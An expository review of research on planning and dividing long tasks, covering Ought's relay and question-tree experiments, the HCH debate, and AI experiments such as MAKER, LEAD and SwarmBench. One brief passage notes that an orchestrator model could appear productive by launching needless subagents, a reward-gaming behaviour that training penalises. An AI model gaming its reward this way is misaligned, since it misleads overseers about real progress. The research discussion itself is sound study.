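Reversible steps matter just as much, because late feedback is useful only if the planner can still act on it. The team can redesign a printed bill in any month but can't recover deleted readings. To keep their controller out of dead ends, Pannek and Worthmann assume that every permitted state has an action leading to another permitted state. Perez and colleagues call a condition of this kind "very hard to ensure". In *The FF Planning System* (2011), the planner FF failed on some transport problems in which an important vehicle could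 run out of fuel. Adding randomness to its search didn't keep it out of dead ends.

The planner also needs a way to measure whether it is getting closer to the goal. FF estimates the remaining distance as if actions never undid anything. *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works* (2011) examined 30 kinds of planning problem and proved that, with an idealised version of this measure, FF's search solves 12 of them in a time that grows only moderately with their size. Other measures can be misleading. In the billing project, a count of finished modules would have risen steadily for six months while the meter part was discarding the readings. In the 20-step problem, earnings so far make B look worse than A until the ninth step.

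Late payoffs, irreversible commitments and dead ends can each cause a planner that looks only a short way ahead to fail, but they rarely affect every decision in a project. Most choices in the billing system, such as the layout of a screen or the order of the tests, are easy to change a month later. A few are hard to change, including which data to keep and what each part must deliver to the others. A short-horizon planner that could recognise those few decisions could ask for help with them, or choose the option that is easiest to undo, and leave the rest to replanning.

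## Experiments with people who each see a small part of a task

The formal models assume that every new planner starts with full knowledge of where the project stands. An architect who joins the billing project on a Friday would have to work that out from other people's notes. In 2018 and 2019, researchers tested how much people can get done under similar limits by giving each person only a few minutes on a problem or showing them only a small part of it.

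### Factored cognition and HCH

Ought, a research nonprofit, did most of this work to test whether factored cognition can answer difficult questions. In the strictest version, every subtask is self-contained, so someone can work on one piece of a physics problem without having seen the whole problem or even knowing that it is about physics. In ordinary teamwork, by contrast, everyone usually knows what the team is trying to make.

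Paul Christiano's HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", takes the idea to its limit. A person gets a question and a short time to answer it, say an hour. They can pass subquestions to copies of themselves, who each get an hour and can do the same. To find out whether the billing system can handle a price rise on the 15th, the first person might ask one copy what data the charges part needs and another what data the meter part keeps, then compare the answers. If everyone above the bottom level asks two subquestions, a tree with eleven levels contains 2,047 people. Together they have about as many hours as the engineer who would take a year to write the system.

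HCH is a template for training AI systems. A developer would train a model to imitate the person, let it consult copies of itself, train a second model to imitate the answers of the whole group, and repeat. Short tasks make this practical, because it is much easier to record many people working for ten minutes than for ten years. Everyone in the tree divides up work, but nobody spends more than an hour doing so, so the scheme can do long projects only if planning them never requires one person to work longer than that.

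Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objected that nobody in such a system would understand what it was doing as a whole. In MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), which includes Christiano's replies, Yudkowsky imagined agents that each run for at most a day, starting with a knowledge of arithmetic and bright enough to understand algebra by the evening. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that depends on calculus. They might carry out the steps of a cleverer program without understanding it, as a clerk could work through a computer's instructions on paper, but then, he argued, their good intentions would have no influence on what the program did.

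This objection goes further than the planner argument, which is that workers with little time will choose bad subtasks. In Yudkowsky's example, there may be no good subtasks to choose, because workers don't have time to learn calculus and so can't do any piece that requires it.

Christiano agreed that delegating to copies can't beat letting one person think for as long as they like. But he expected even people with little time to reach good enough answers eventually. He said the obvious way to convince Yudkowsky was to "actually run the experiment", once they had found simple tasks on which their predictions differed.

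### The relay experiment

Ben Goldhaber worked with Ought to run an experiment called Relay from September to November 2018. The problems were much easier than Yudkowsky's and came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing programs. One of the simpler puzzles is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers.

The first player got the puzzle, along with a shared document for notes and a code editor. After ten minutes, a new player who had seen none of the work took over the document and the code. The relay ended when someone computed the right answer, which the website could confirm. Nobody told the players how to divide the work, so each of them both planned and executed during their turn.

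In all, 103 programmers volunteered. They started 40 problems, of which 25 had chains of more than five players, and solved four in 48 hours of work. Four of the relays show how differently they could go:

| Problem | Turns | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Prize Strings | 3 | Solved |
| Empty Chairs | 7 | Unsolved, with significant progress |
| A Scoop of Blancmange | 13 | Answer wrong by 0.00000001 |
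| Pandigital Step Numbers | 41 | Unsolved |

Solving four problems out of 40 is a better result than it sounds, because many of the unsolved problems got less time than a single person might have needed. The organisers thought that one of their players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. Ought, whose report at the time gives slightly lower totals, counted 281 turns, an average of seven turns or 70 minutes per problem, but about fifteen of the 40 problems got no more than five turns.

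In the longest relay, 41 players spent nearly seven hours on a puzzle about numbers that contain every digit and whose neighbouring digits differ by one. They made substantial progress, but one line of the program recorded the first digit of each number wrongly, and the mistake was still there when the last player finished. The organisers thought it probably contributed to the failure to solve the puzzle. To find it, a player would have had to understand both the puzzle and the code in ten minutes, and Project Euler only confirms whether the final answer is right. The players divided the work well enough to get most of the way to a solution, but they lacked a way of catching errors.

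One player later described opening some problems to find a ten-page list of everything people had tried, with no clear next step. In a few cases, reading it took the full ten minutes. The player made the most progress when there was a self-contained next step. On one puzzle about prime numbers, for example, it was clear from the notes that the program needed a fast test of whether a number is prime, and the player could write that test in one turn without understanding the rest.

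Some players learned to write for their successors. They used brackets and strikethrough to mark which notes to read and which to skip, and some spent their turns tidying up and listing next steps. Ought also found that it helped to restate the problem in simpler terms and to write tests for finished pieces. Such a test lets programmers confirm one part of the solution before the rest is ready, as the clicking dials do for Simon's safe-breaker.

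Goldhaber and Owain Evans, who wrote up the experiment, concluded only that relays of inexperienced players are "probably" less efficient than solo work on these puzzles. They hadn't made a rigorous comparison with people working alone, and they thought players might improve as they developed ways of coordinating. According to Ought, skill also varied so much that some players couldn't have solved the puzzles by themselves, so it was hard to tell whether dividing the work had caused a failure. When a reader asked what the result meant for factored cognition in general, Goldhaber replied that there wasn't much to conclude.

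### Trees of questions

A relay player may look at everything they have time to read, but Ought's Mosaic software showed each person only one question from a tree of questions. The person could either answer it or pass on subquestions.

In late 2018 Ought held seven one-hour sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations. Participants mostly worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam, usually with 90 seconds per piece of work. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took the groups at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few. Ought was confident that the groups could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time. It also suspected that the 90-second limit made people frantic, and came to prefer limiting how many characters each person could read and write.

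A slowdown of about twelve times is a serious problem for Christiano's purpose, since he had told Yudkowsky that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly be too much. It matters less for the planner argument, which is that workers who each contribute only briefly will fail to finish the task, however long they take in total.

Ought had expected human managers to decide who should work on which question next, but this was harder than expected, so a scheduling program took over. It spread the work evenly, kept people from working on the same question at once, and had subquestions answered before the questions that depended on them. A few fixed rules were therefore enough for this part of the planner's job, but not for choosing good subquestions.

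In March 2019 Ought switched from asking groups to produce answers to asking them to judge answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that producing answers to any interesting question required extremely large trees, and that checking a solution is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku. In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a critic thought of a music album but could read at most 650 characters, far less than the whole review. Two experts who had read the review gave different answers, and one of them was trying to deceive the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions. The experts again gave two competing answers to each, and a new judge with the same limits had to choose between them.

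These trees also became very large. In an extreme case, 22 people worked through 195 assignments on 42 subquestions over more than two months without reaching a verdict on the top-level question.

Ought had also hoped that people would find good ways of dividing the questions as they tried to win the game. Some interesting tactics appeared, but many worked only for the rules of this game or for questions about music reviews. Ought concluded that a few people needed to work on strategies in a concentrated way, "not intermittent time here and there", and that a background in probability and logic helped. This is better evidence for the planner argument than anything in the relay, because it suggests that inventing a good method of division takes sustained work, even if each person can apply the finished method in a few minutes.

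### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought (2020) then ran a simpler test, in which experts divided the task and judges only evaluated the pieces. An expert read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then built an argument for the claim out of subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert chose quotations to rebut it. Each judge saw one step of the argument, without the review or the other steps, and estimated how likely the claim in that step was to be true. If the judges' combined estimate for any step was too low, the whole claim counted as false.

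The main analysis covered 49 arguments and 2,722 judgments. Ought compared three versions of each argument, choosing rules for combining the estimates that would let through few false claims:

| Version of the argument | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Claim, subclaims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

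The judges learned something from the arguments. When they saw only the claims and had to guess, they judged 20 of 51 correctly, no better than chance. But Ought picked the rules after seeing the data, separately for each version, and the results depended heavily on them. In the version with subclaims, the chosen rule accepted a step only if every judge gave it a probability of at least about 23%. Two other rules Ought tried on this version gave accuracies of 59% and 55%. The results also don't show whether adding subclaims helped.

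The mistakes are more informative than the scores because they show how judges could fail when the evidence was spread across a review and they saw only 200 characters of it. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which might describe teenagers. The whole review made clear that they were immature adults, because one was a college graduate and other remarks pointed the same way, but no short quotation could convey this. True claims could be hard to support for the same reason. A critic might show that a film is good over a long paragraph in which no single sentence says much about its quality.

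The judges also had trouble noticing missing evidence. Under one of the other rules, they accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases they had overlooked that the argument lacked something it needed. The rebuttals couldn't point this out because they had to consist of quotations, and no sentence in the review said what was missing. Ought proposed letting experts rebut arguments in their own words, and hoped eventually to use much deeper trees on whole collections of books. But it ended these experiments and went on to build Elicit, which was at first a tool for forecasters.

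### The dispute over the relay result

In 2022 John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, cited the relay as confirmation that people are bad at dividing up intellectual work. A participant had told him that the shared notes were mostly useless and that players kept repeating one another's work. Eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore the notes and solve the whole puzzle in a single turn. Wentworth argued that anyone who had worked at a company with more than a dozen people would have expected this. He called his post an uncharitable rant that was harsher than his considered view.

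The story is second-hand, and some details don't match the published account. Wentworth thought turns lasted five minutes, though he wasn't sure, but the published account gives ten. The three players who solved Prize Strings built on one another's work. But if a single strong programmer was responsible for some of the other successes, even the four solved problems are weak evidence in favour of dividing the work.

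Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, had predicted something similar before anyone played. For a puzzle that would take one person 45 minutes, Shah thought the fifth player might ignore the first four and work out the answer. For a harder puzzle about cubes, Shah expected a relay to take more than 50 times as long as one person, which would require over 1,500 players. Yet Shah remained fairly optimistic about factored cognition with AI systems, so the two researchers disagreed more about whether the relay resembles HCH than about the relay itself.

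Wentworth argued mainly from ordinary working life. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows contract law, but Wentworth expected an owner who was also a lawyer to write a better contract than the two could together. Byrnes (2021) had already described the same difficulty in engineering, in *Solving the whole AGI control problem, version 0.0001*, and repeated the passage in reply to Wentworth. Byrnes grants that ten people can design a better device than any of them could alone. But in the teams Byrnes worked on, people had to keep explaining things to one another until their understanding of the task heavily overlapped. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with a laser was to change an algorithm, and only someone who understood both would think of it. Byrnes expects a project to collapse if 100 people work on it instead of ten and each spends a tenth as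 much time.

Byrnes's argument about the global view explains why good notes might not be enough. Their writer would have to know in advance that the algorithm's designer should hear about the laser. In another comment, Byrnes compared factored cognition to presenting a report at a meeting and then leaving the room, so that the presenter can't speak up when a colleague suggests an idea that failed last week.

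One of Wentworth's readers pointed out that large companies achieve things that individuals can't. Wentworth answered that 100 people have 100 times as many hours, and that the question is whether they can succeed when each does only a small, simple task. His reply is fair, but it also weakens his own use of companies as evidence. Company employees stay for months or years and learn a great deal about the whole task, so their successes and failures provide little evidence about workers who leave after ten minutes.

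Wei Dai, who also writes about AI safety, doubted that the problems of human organisations would carry over to HCH. Dai argued that the copies in HCH would share goals, and that it could have as many coordinators as it needed, whereas good human coordinators are scarce and expensive. Dai also noted that economists attribute much of the inefficiency in firms to conflicts of interest, and that their theories would mostly fail without such conflicts.

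Wentworth replied that people with a common goal still have trouble finding out what each piece of work costs and whose mistake caused a failure. He had worked at startups of about 20 people where hardly anyone tried to take undue credit, but they still had plenty of coordination problems. Another commenter described a shared house early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The housemates spent hours each week negotiating what everyone could do, until they agreed that each would pay the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection. They trusted one another to report honestly, so the charge was mainly useful for showing how much an outing cost the others. Dai accepted the example but questioned whether it mattered for HCH, which in theory has unlimited free labour to work out such costs.

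Shah's best argument was that if one AI model fills every role, its developers can work out an elaborate procedure once and every copy will know it, whereas in a human organisation every new employee has to learn how the others work. Wentworth accepted this, and added that if proposals like HCH depend on it, testing it on people should be a high priority. He was less impressed by Shah's point that HCH could be vastly larger than any human bureaucracy, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

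### Longer turns and more practice

The relay didn't test Shah's argument, because hardly any of the players had time to practise. The 98 people in Ought's count took fewer than three turns each on average, and Ought noticed that players needed several turns to understand that they should focus more on helping the next person than on making progress themselves. A better trial would train a fixed team in one method. It would also have equally skilled people work alone on the same puzzles, to show how many of the failures came from dividing the work.

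The length of a turn may matter as much as practice. Suppose a puzzle needs an hour of useful work and each new player spends eight minutes catching up. With ten-minute turns, each player adds two minutes of work, so the puzzle takes 30 players and five hours. With half-hour turns, each adds 22 minutes, and three players are enough. But if catching up takes the full ten minutes, as it sometimes did in the relay, players with ten-minute turns will never finish, however many there are. Shah would have been significantly more optimistic about half-hour turns, even on somewhat harder problems. A failure with ten-minute turns therefore doesn't rule out success with hour-long ones, and it is even weaker evidence about AI models, which can read ten pages in seconds.

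Small trials with volunteers are better at showing that something is possible. Three strangers solved Prize Strings in ten-minute turns, which proves that some puzzles don't need anyone to work on them from start to finish. Such trials can also expose particular weaknesses, such as the bug that was still there after 41 players, but they can't establish that a trained team would have the same trouble.

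The results of Ought's 2019 judging experiments are harder to explain by inexperience. By October, more than 60 people were working on them for a total of over 150 hours a week, and Ought still hadn't shown that the method worked reliably. Ought responded by having its own staff design the strategies and then testing whether participants could carry them out. If that approach works, long-horizon competence may still be necessary, but only for the people who develop the method. They could develop it once for each kind of task, long before any particular project begins.

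## Experiments in which AI models are given the division of the task

Ought's volunteers mostly had to divide the work as well as do it, so when they failed, it was hard to tell whether the problem was in the division or the execution. In other experiments, people choose the steps in advance and AI models only carry them out. These experiments test sustained execution and require little foresight or overview of the whole task.

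### Early tests on GPT-3

Some of the first tests used GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. The research group EleutherAI gave it arithmetic problems such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6. GPT-3 got 15% of the simplest problems right when it answered directly. It got 66% right when the prompt contained examples worked out one operation at a time and it wrote out its own steps in the same way. With three levels of nesting, it got 2% right answering directly and 17% right writing out the steps, partly because one wrong step often made all the later steps wrong.

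Worked examples made almost no difference to GPT-3's performance on a set of multiple-choice word problems. It scored about 22%, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. EleutherAI suspected that the examples left out the hardest steps, such as recognising that a problem requires multiplying speed by time. GPT-3 had to work out what to do next in the word problems, whereas a fixed rule determined this in the arithmetic problems.

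Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI divided a much larger task in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). They wanted summaries of whole novels, which were far too long for GPT-3 to read at once. A simple program cut each book into passages. A version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary remained. On 40 popular books from 2020, readers gave more than 5% of the best model's summaries six points out of seven, but on average the summaries were much worse than those written by people.

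Some mistakes came from the division itself. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand, and the model, working from that passage alone, reported a proposal of marriage. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. Wu and colleagues also worried that a theme that builds up through small details, such as a growing resentment, would be left out of the book's summary if each detail was too minor for a chapter summary. Cutting the book in different places might not help, because the evidence is spread over all the pieces. Ought's judges had the same trouble with short quotations from film reviews.

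### Execution with the plan supplied

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* describes a test that requires almost only execution, whereas summarising a novel also requires understanding. The researchers gave models a list of 100 common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right nearly every time. But Qwen3-32B, which performed best in this test, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts.

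If a model gets each step right with a constant probability *p*, it has a 50% chance of completing ln 0.5/ln *p* steps without a mistake. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, so a small gain in accuracy can greatly increase the number of steps a model can complete. But the models' accuracy fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. The more wrong totals the record contained, the more mistakes the models made on turn 100. Accuracy fell somewhat even when the record was entirely correct, because models do worse with long inputs. The largest models were largely unaffected by length, but wrong totals still made them less accurate.

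Models trained to reason before answering didn't have this weakness, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. They could also carry out many more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, while Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120 at the same threshold. These were leading models in the summer of 2025.

Hiding all but the most recent turns helped a model that didn't reason first. This works because the latest total contains everything needed from earlier turns. A novel has no such short summary, and neither does the billing project if the architect relies on unwritten knowledge.

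*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested models on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three pegs, and gave them an explicit rule for finding each move. Accuracy fell on longer sequences of moves, in the pattern that accumulating small random errors would produce. If the errors are random, someone dividing up a task can remove them by repeating each step and comparing the answers.

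### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, using a system called MAKER. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Leading models that tried to write out the whole solution had rarely succeeded with more than five or six disks, which take 31 or 63 moves.

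MAKER used a separate call to a language model for every move, each with a new context. The prompt contained the rules, the current position, the previous move and a complete strategy. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move hadn't involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that didn't involve it. The model answered with a move and the resulting position, both of which went into the next prompt.

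For each move, MAKER collected answers until one of them had *k* more votes than any other. Suppose each vote is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong votes agree with one another, which is the worst case. Take any series of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead. If every right vote in it had been wrong and every wrong vote right, the wrong answer would have won by *k*. The first series is (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* times as likely as the second. The same is true of every such pair, so the right answer wins with probability

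1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

For a model that is right 99% of the time, the formula gives these results on the 20-disk puzzle:

| Required lead (*k*) | Chance of choosing a wrong move | Average votes per move | Chance of a flawless run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1.0 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 2.0 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 3.1 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 4.1 | 99% |

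With a required lead of three votes, MAKER would make about one mistake per million moves, which is still too many. Raising the lead to four requires about one more vote per move and makes success almost certain. Each vote added to the required lead lets MAKER handle a task about 99 times as long with the same reliability.

Voting works best on very short steps. If each call made 1,000 moves, two answers would count as the same only if all 1,000 moves matched, which would rarely happen. According to Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula, solving the puzzle this way would cost more than 10,000 times as much as solving it in very short steps.

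The full run used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that got about one move in 1,000 wrong. At that error rate, a lead of three votes should be enough 99.9% of the time, and MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. It also discarded badly formatted answers and very long ones, because answers above a certain length were wrong about 10% of the time.

The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, but they may not have been on move 10,241, which took 18 votes to settle. In the wrong answers, the model had read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end and mistaken the bottom disk for the top one. A lack of independence may also explain why voting barely helped with the running totals in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. There, every vote was based on the same record, including its mistakes, whereas each vote in MAKER was based only on the current position.

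Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short computer program can solve the Towers of Hanoi. They used the puzzle to test reliability, and their result is strong evidence about that. A model that would almost certainly fail within 10,000 moves by itself completed over a million when someone else supplied the steps and MAKER compared its answers.

### Steps that go wrong again and again

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) applied MAKER's approach to a puzzle called Checkers Jumping. The puzzle starts with a row of red checkers on the left, the same number of blue ones on the right, and one empty space between them. The two colours have to change places by sliding into the space or jumping over a single checker of the other colour. With 13 checkers on each side, this takes 195 moves. The prompt again contained a strategy, and each call made one move from the current position.

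OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got most moves right nearly every time, but at some puzzle sizes they got a few moves wrong more than half the time. On the hardest moves, they usually chose the correct move but wrote down the new position wrongly. In a long row of one colour, o4-mini tended to leave out a checker and GPT-5.2 tended to add one.

Voting lowers accuracy on such moves. If a model is right 40% of the time and the wrong answers agree, a vote that requires a lead of three picks the right answer only 23% of the time, and requiring a larger lead lowers that figure further. The next call then starts from the wrong position. Starting every call afresh protects the model from its earlier mistakes, but it also keeps the model from noticing them, because it has no earlier positions to compare with the current one. Pushkin and Abbé call this the "no-recovery bottleneck".

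The paper's own method, LEAD, lets the model look a little further ahead. It first prompts the model for the next move several times and accepts the answer if all the replies agree. If they don't, it prompts for the next eight moves, starting from both the current position and the one before it. It discards any sequence that contradicts the move already made. Each remaining sequence counts as one vote on the present move, and voting continues until one answer leads by three votes. If the model makes a mistake, the moves that follow may not fit, which gives the model a chance to correct it. The model may also get a difficult position right by reaching it from an easier one.

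| Model | Checkers per side | Moves | Solved with one call per move | Solved with voting | Solved with LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
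| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 always solved the puzzle with 14 checkers per side, never solved it with 15, and nearly always solved it with 16. A single hard move in some of the puzzles can explain this pattern, but task length can't. Different models had trouble with different moves, so a vote among several models might also work.

LEAD isn't always better than voting, and it used roughly four to twenty times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write). Looking ahead also made o4-mini slightly less accurate on easy moves. When the puzzle had 14 checkers per side, a Qwen3 model solved it 84% of the time with LEAD and 100% of the time with voting.

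LEAD resembles receding-horizon planning because it looks eight moves ahead and commits to one. It suggests that an executor may need to see somewhat more than its own step, but far less than the whole task.

### What a check has to catch

Voting finds the answer that a model gives most often, which isn't always the right one. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) contrasts MAKER's repeated random samples with the deterministic checks in the paper's own theory. A deterministic check can reject a wrong answer even if every sample agrees on it. In Checkers Jumping, for example, a program that counted the checkers would catch the typical mistakes on the hardest moves. MAKER used such a check to discard any position that didn't contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. The voting method in the table had no such filter, so the full MAKER system might do better on Checkers Jumping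 than voting alone.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how good the checking must be. In its model, an executor retries each step until an answer passes a check, and later steps build on that answer. More retries make the executor less likely to get stuck, but they don't make the passing answers more accurate, because accuracy depends on the executor and the check. If nobody can repair a mistake once it has passed, *N* steps are sure to reach an overall success rate of 1 − *δ* only if the share of passing answers that are wrong is below 1 − (1 − *δ*)^(1/*N*).

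For the billing system's 2,000 one-hour pieces and a 95% chance of success, that share is about 1 in 39,000. If the executor gets 99% of pieces right and the check never rejects a good one, the check must catch all but about 1 in 400 of the faulty pieces. A team that can fix its mistakes later could use a weaker check, and Liu and colleagues note that their limit doesn't apply to systems that repair errors.

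Neither voting nor checking each piece would have preserved the daily meter readings. If ten programmers had independently written the meter part, all ten would have followed their instructions and passed on one total per month, so the vote would have been unanimous and the part would have passed its tests.

### Where the division came from

Meyerson and colleagues say they assume that somebody has already defined the steps, and they call the automatic discovery of the best divisions an "open question". They also ask whether some important problems have no suitable division, or have one that would take too much computation to find.

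MAKER provided a rule for choosing the next move and specified what each model call needed to see. Deciding what to show was easy because the current position and the previous move contain everything relevant. It was much harder for the novels, where nobody could know in advance which details from earlier chapters would matter. The water company's engineer made the same kind of decision about the meter part.

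Language models often suggest the rule themselves when nobody gives them a strategy, so a model could probably have divided this task too. But people have studied the Towers of Hanoi for more than a century, and the solution is in many textbooks. Meyerson and colleagues left the choice of steps to people, except in a preliminary test where models split up multiplications themselves. Their main result is therefore evidence that a very long task doesn't need an executor with a long horizon, but it doesn't show what the planner needs.

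MAKER suggests how a series of short-lived planners might avoid building up errors, by voting on each planning decision. But voting works only when answers match and most voters give the right one. Meyerson and colleagues expect both conditions to be harder to meet when models have to come up with ideas and plans. Ten architects might propose ten different ways to divide the billing system. Even if most of them agreed on one, it might throw away the daily readings.

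## Experiments that change the AI planner, or how often it replans

MAKER completed a million moves with a plan that people supplied. To find out what a planner needs, researchers have to let AI models do the planning and change one thing at a time. Some have used a weaker or stronger model as the planner while keeping the executor the same. Others have kept the planner and changed how often it replans.

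### One weaker model at a time

Cao and Liu (2026), in *PSE*, tested an AI agent on 600 simulated business tasks from sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and human resources. The agent has to find the right software tools and use them in the right order. Cao and Liu split its work into three roles. On each turn, a planning model decides whether to search for more tools, use a tool or stop. If it decides to use a tool, a selection model picks which one and an execution model fills in the details. Cao and Liu first used Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest of the three Anthropic models in the test, for all three roles. They then gave one role at a time to a weaker model, either Haiku 5.5 or Sonnet 5.5.

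| Role given to the weaker model | Tasks completed with Haiku in that role | Tasks completed with Sonnet in that role |
|---|---|---|
| None (Opus in every role) | 33% | 33% |
| Planning | 19% | 28% |
| Selection | 26% | 32% |
| Execution | 23% | 30% |

These figures come from the paper's results table. The paper's text instead gives a fall from 29% to 15% when Haiku takes over the planning, and doesn't explain why the two differ. Planning is the most sensitive role in both the text and the table, but in the table it leads execution by only four percentage points, or 24 tasks, and Cao and Liu ran each task once.

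"Planning" in this experiment means choosing the next kind of action, a much smaller job than dividing up a project. But the planning model makes that choice up to 50 times per task, and if it stops too early, the attempt fails no matter how good the other two models are.

Cao and Liu also had Opus write a guide to the usual workflows in each business area. They gave the guide to models working alone, along with a list of the tools that the tasks in that area required. Haiku's success rate rose from 14% to 38%, above the 33% that Opus achieved without the guide. The guide gave a weak planner foresight that somebody else had written down, as a rule like "never throw away raw data" would for the water company's architects.

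The guide doesn't account for all of Haiku's improvement, since Haiku also received a list of tools and didn't have to search for them. The guide and list together helped Opus almost as much, raising it from 33% to 55%. The gap between the two models shrank only from 19 points to 17, so written instructions added to the planner's own ability without replacing it.

### A planner that doesn't know the websites

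*Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) varied both the planner and the executor on 165 web tasks, on sites such as a map, a discussion forum and an online shop. If the task is to follow the top contributor to a software project, for example, the planner might write two steps: open the list of contributors, then identify the top one and follow them. The executor turns each step into clicks and typing. Both roles used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, with or without extra training.

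| Planner | Success with an untrained executor | Success with a trained executor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 37% |
| Untrained | 14% | 24% |
| Trained on 1,113 example plans | 22% | 21% |
| Trained on about 15,000 further plans | 30% | 44% |
| Also trained to replan after every action | 44% | 54% |

Adding an untrained planner to a trained executor cut the executor's success rate from 37% to 24%. Unlike the executor, the planner hadn't learned how the websites work, so following its plan often made things worse. Misplaced subgoals can be similarly harmful in a formal search problem.

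With the best planner, the untrained executor completed 44% of the tasks, more than the trained executor completed without a planner. The planner had many more training examples than the executor, but that probably doesn't fully explain the result, because when Erdogan and colleagues nearly doubled the examples for an executor working without a planner, its success rate rose by less than one percentage point.

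The planner's training is relevant to the difference between a good division existing and someone being able to find it. GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that wrote the example plans, couldn't reliably plan these tasks in advance because it lacked information about the websites. So Erdogan and colleagues gave it records of successful runs and had it write the plan that would have led to each one. An engineer could divide up the billing project in the same way once it was finished. GPT-4o then generated thousands of similar tasks and plans, and a planner trained on all of these wrote better plans for tasks it had never seen.

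The planner therefore learned to plan ahead from earlier runs on similar tasks. Successful runs averaged about eight steps, so no model had to work through a long project to produce this knowledge. But Erdogan and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs some successful runs to start from, and there are none yet for an entirely new kind of project.

### One planner with many workers

An orchestrator is a planner that hands subtasks to other models, called subagents, and combines their results. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models in this role on 400 tasks of eight kinds, including finding the cause of a computer failure and writing a long survey article. Every orchestrator could choose its subagents from the same pool of smaller models. It couldn't use tools or do the task itself, and the benchmark hid part of the material from it so that it had to delegate.

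GPT-5.4 was the best orchestrator, with an average score of 50 out of 100, and a small Qwen model was the worst, with 25. The models in the pool averaged between 18 and 24 when they worked alone, so the best orchestrator scored about twice as high as the strongest of them, and the worst scored barely higher. Not all of the difference comes from how the orchestrators divided the work, because they also chose which models to use and put together the final answer.

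Developers can also train a model specifically for this role. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), the most openly documented industrial example is Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot trained its orchestrator by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and reports that the orchestrator can coordinate up to 100 subagents over 1,500 steps. An orchestrator could look productive by starting many subagents that don't speed up the work, so the training penalises this with a measure called critical steps. Moonshot hasn't released enough detail for others to reproduce its comparisons, and the number of subagents doesn't show how much the training improved the division of work.

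SwarmBench's results suggest that running many subagents and dividing work well are different skills. Kimi K2.5 ran more subagents at once than any other orchestrator but came ninth out of ten for accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash ran fewer subagents than Kimi but saved more time. Kimi may have been at a disadvantage, because Gao and colleagues tested every model in a framework they built themselves rather than the one Moonshot built for Kimi.

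### Dividing the work and putting it back together

Gao and colleagues also had an AI judge score how well each orchestrator divided the task, delegated the pieces and combined the results. Combining the results got the lowest scores overall, and weaker models had particular trouble with it.

*Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues, 2025) measured the parts of the process on a much simpler task. The model, Llama 3 70B, got a list of words and had to write down a particular letter of each, such as the third. It could split the list into shorter lists, split those again if necessary, solve each short list separately and merge the answers. The prompt contained examples of dividing other kinds of problem, but not this one.

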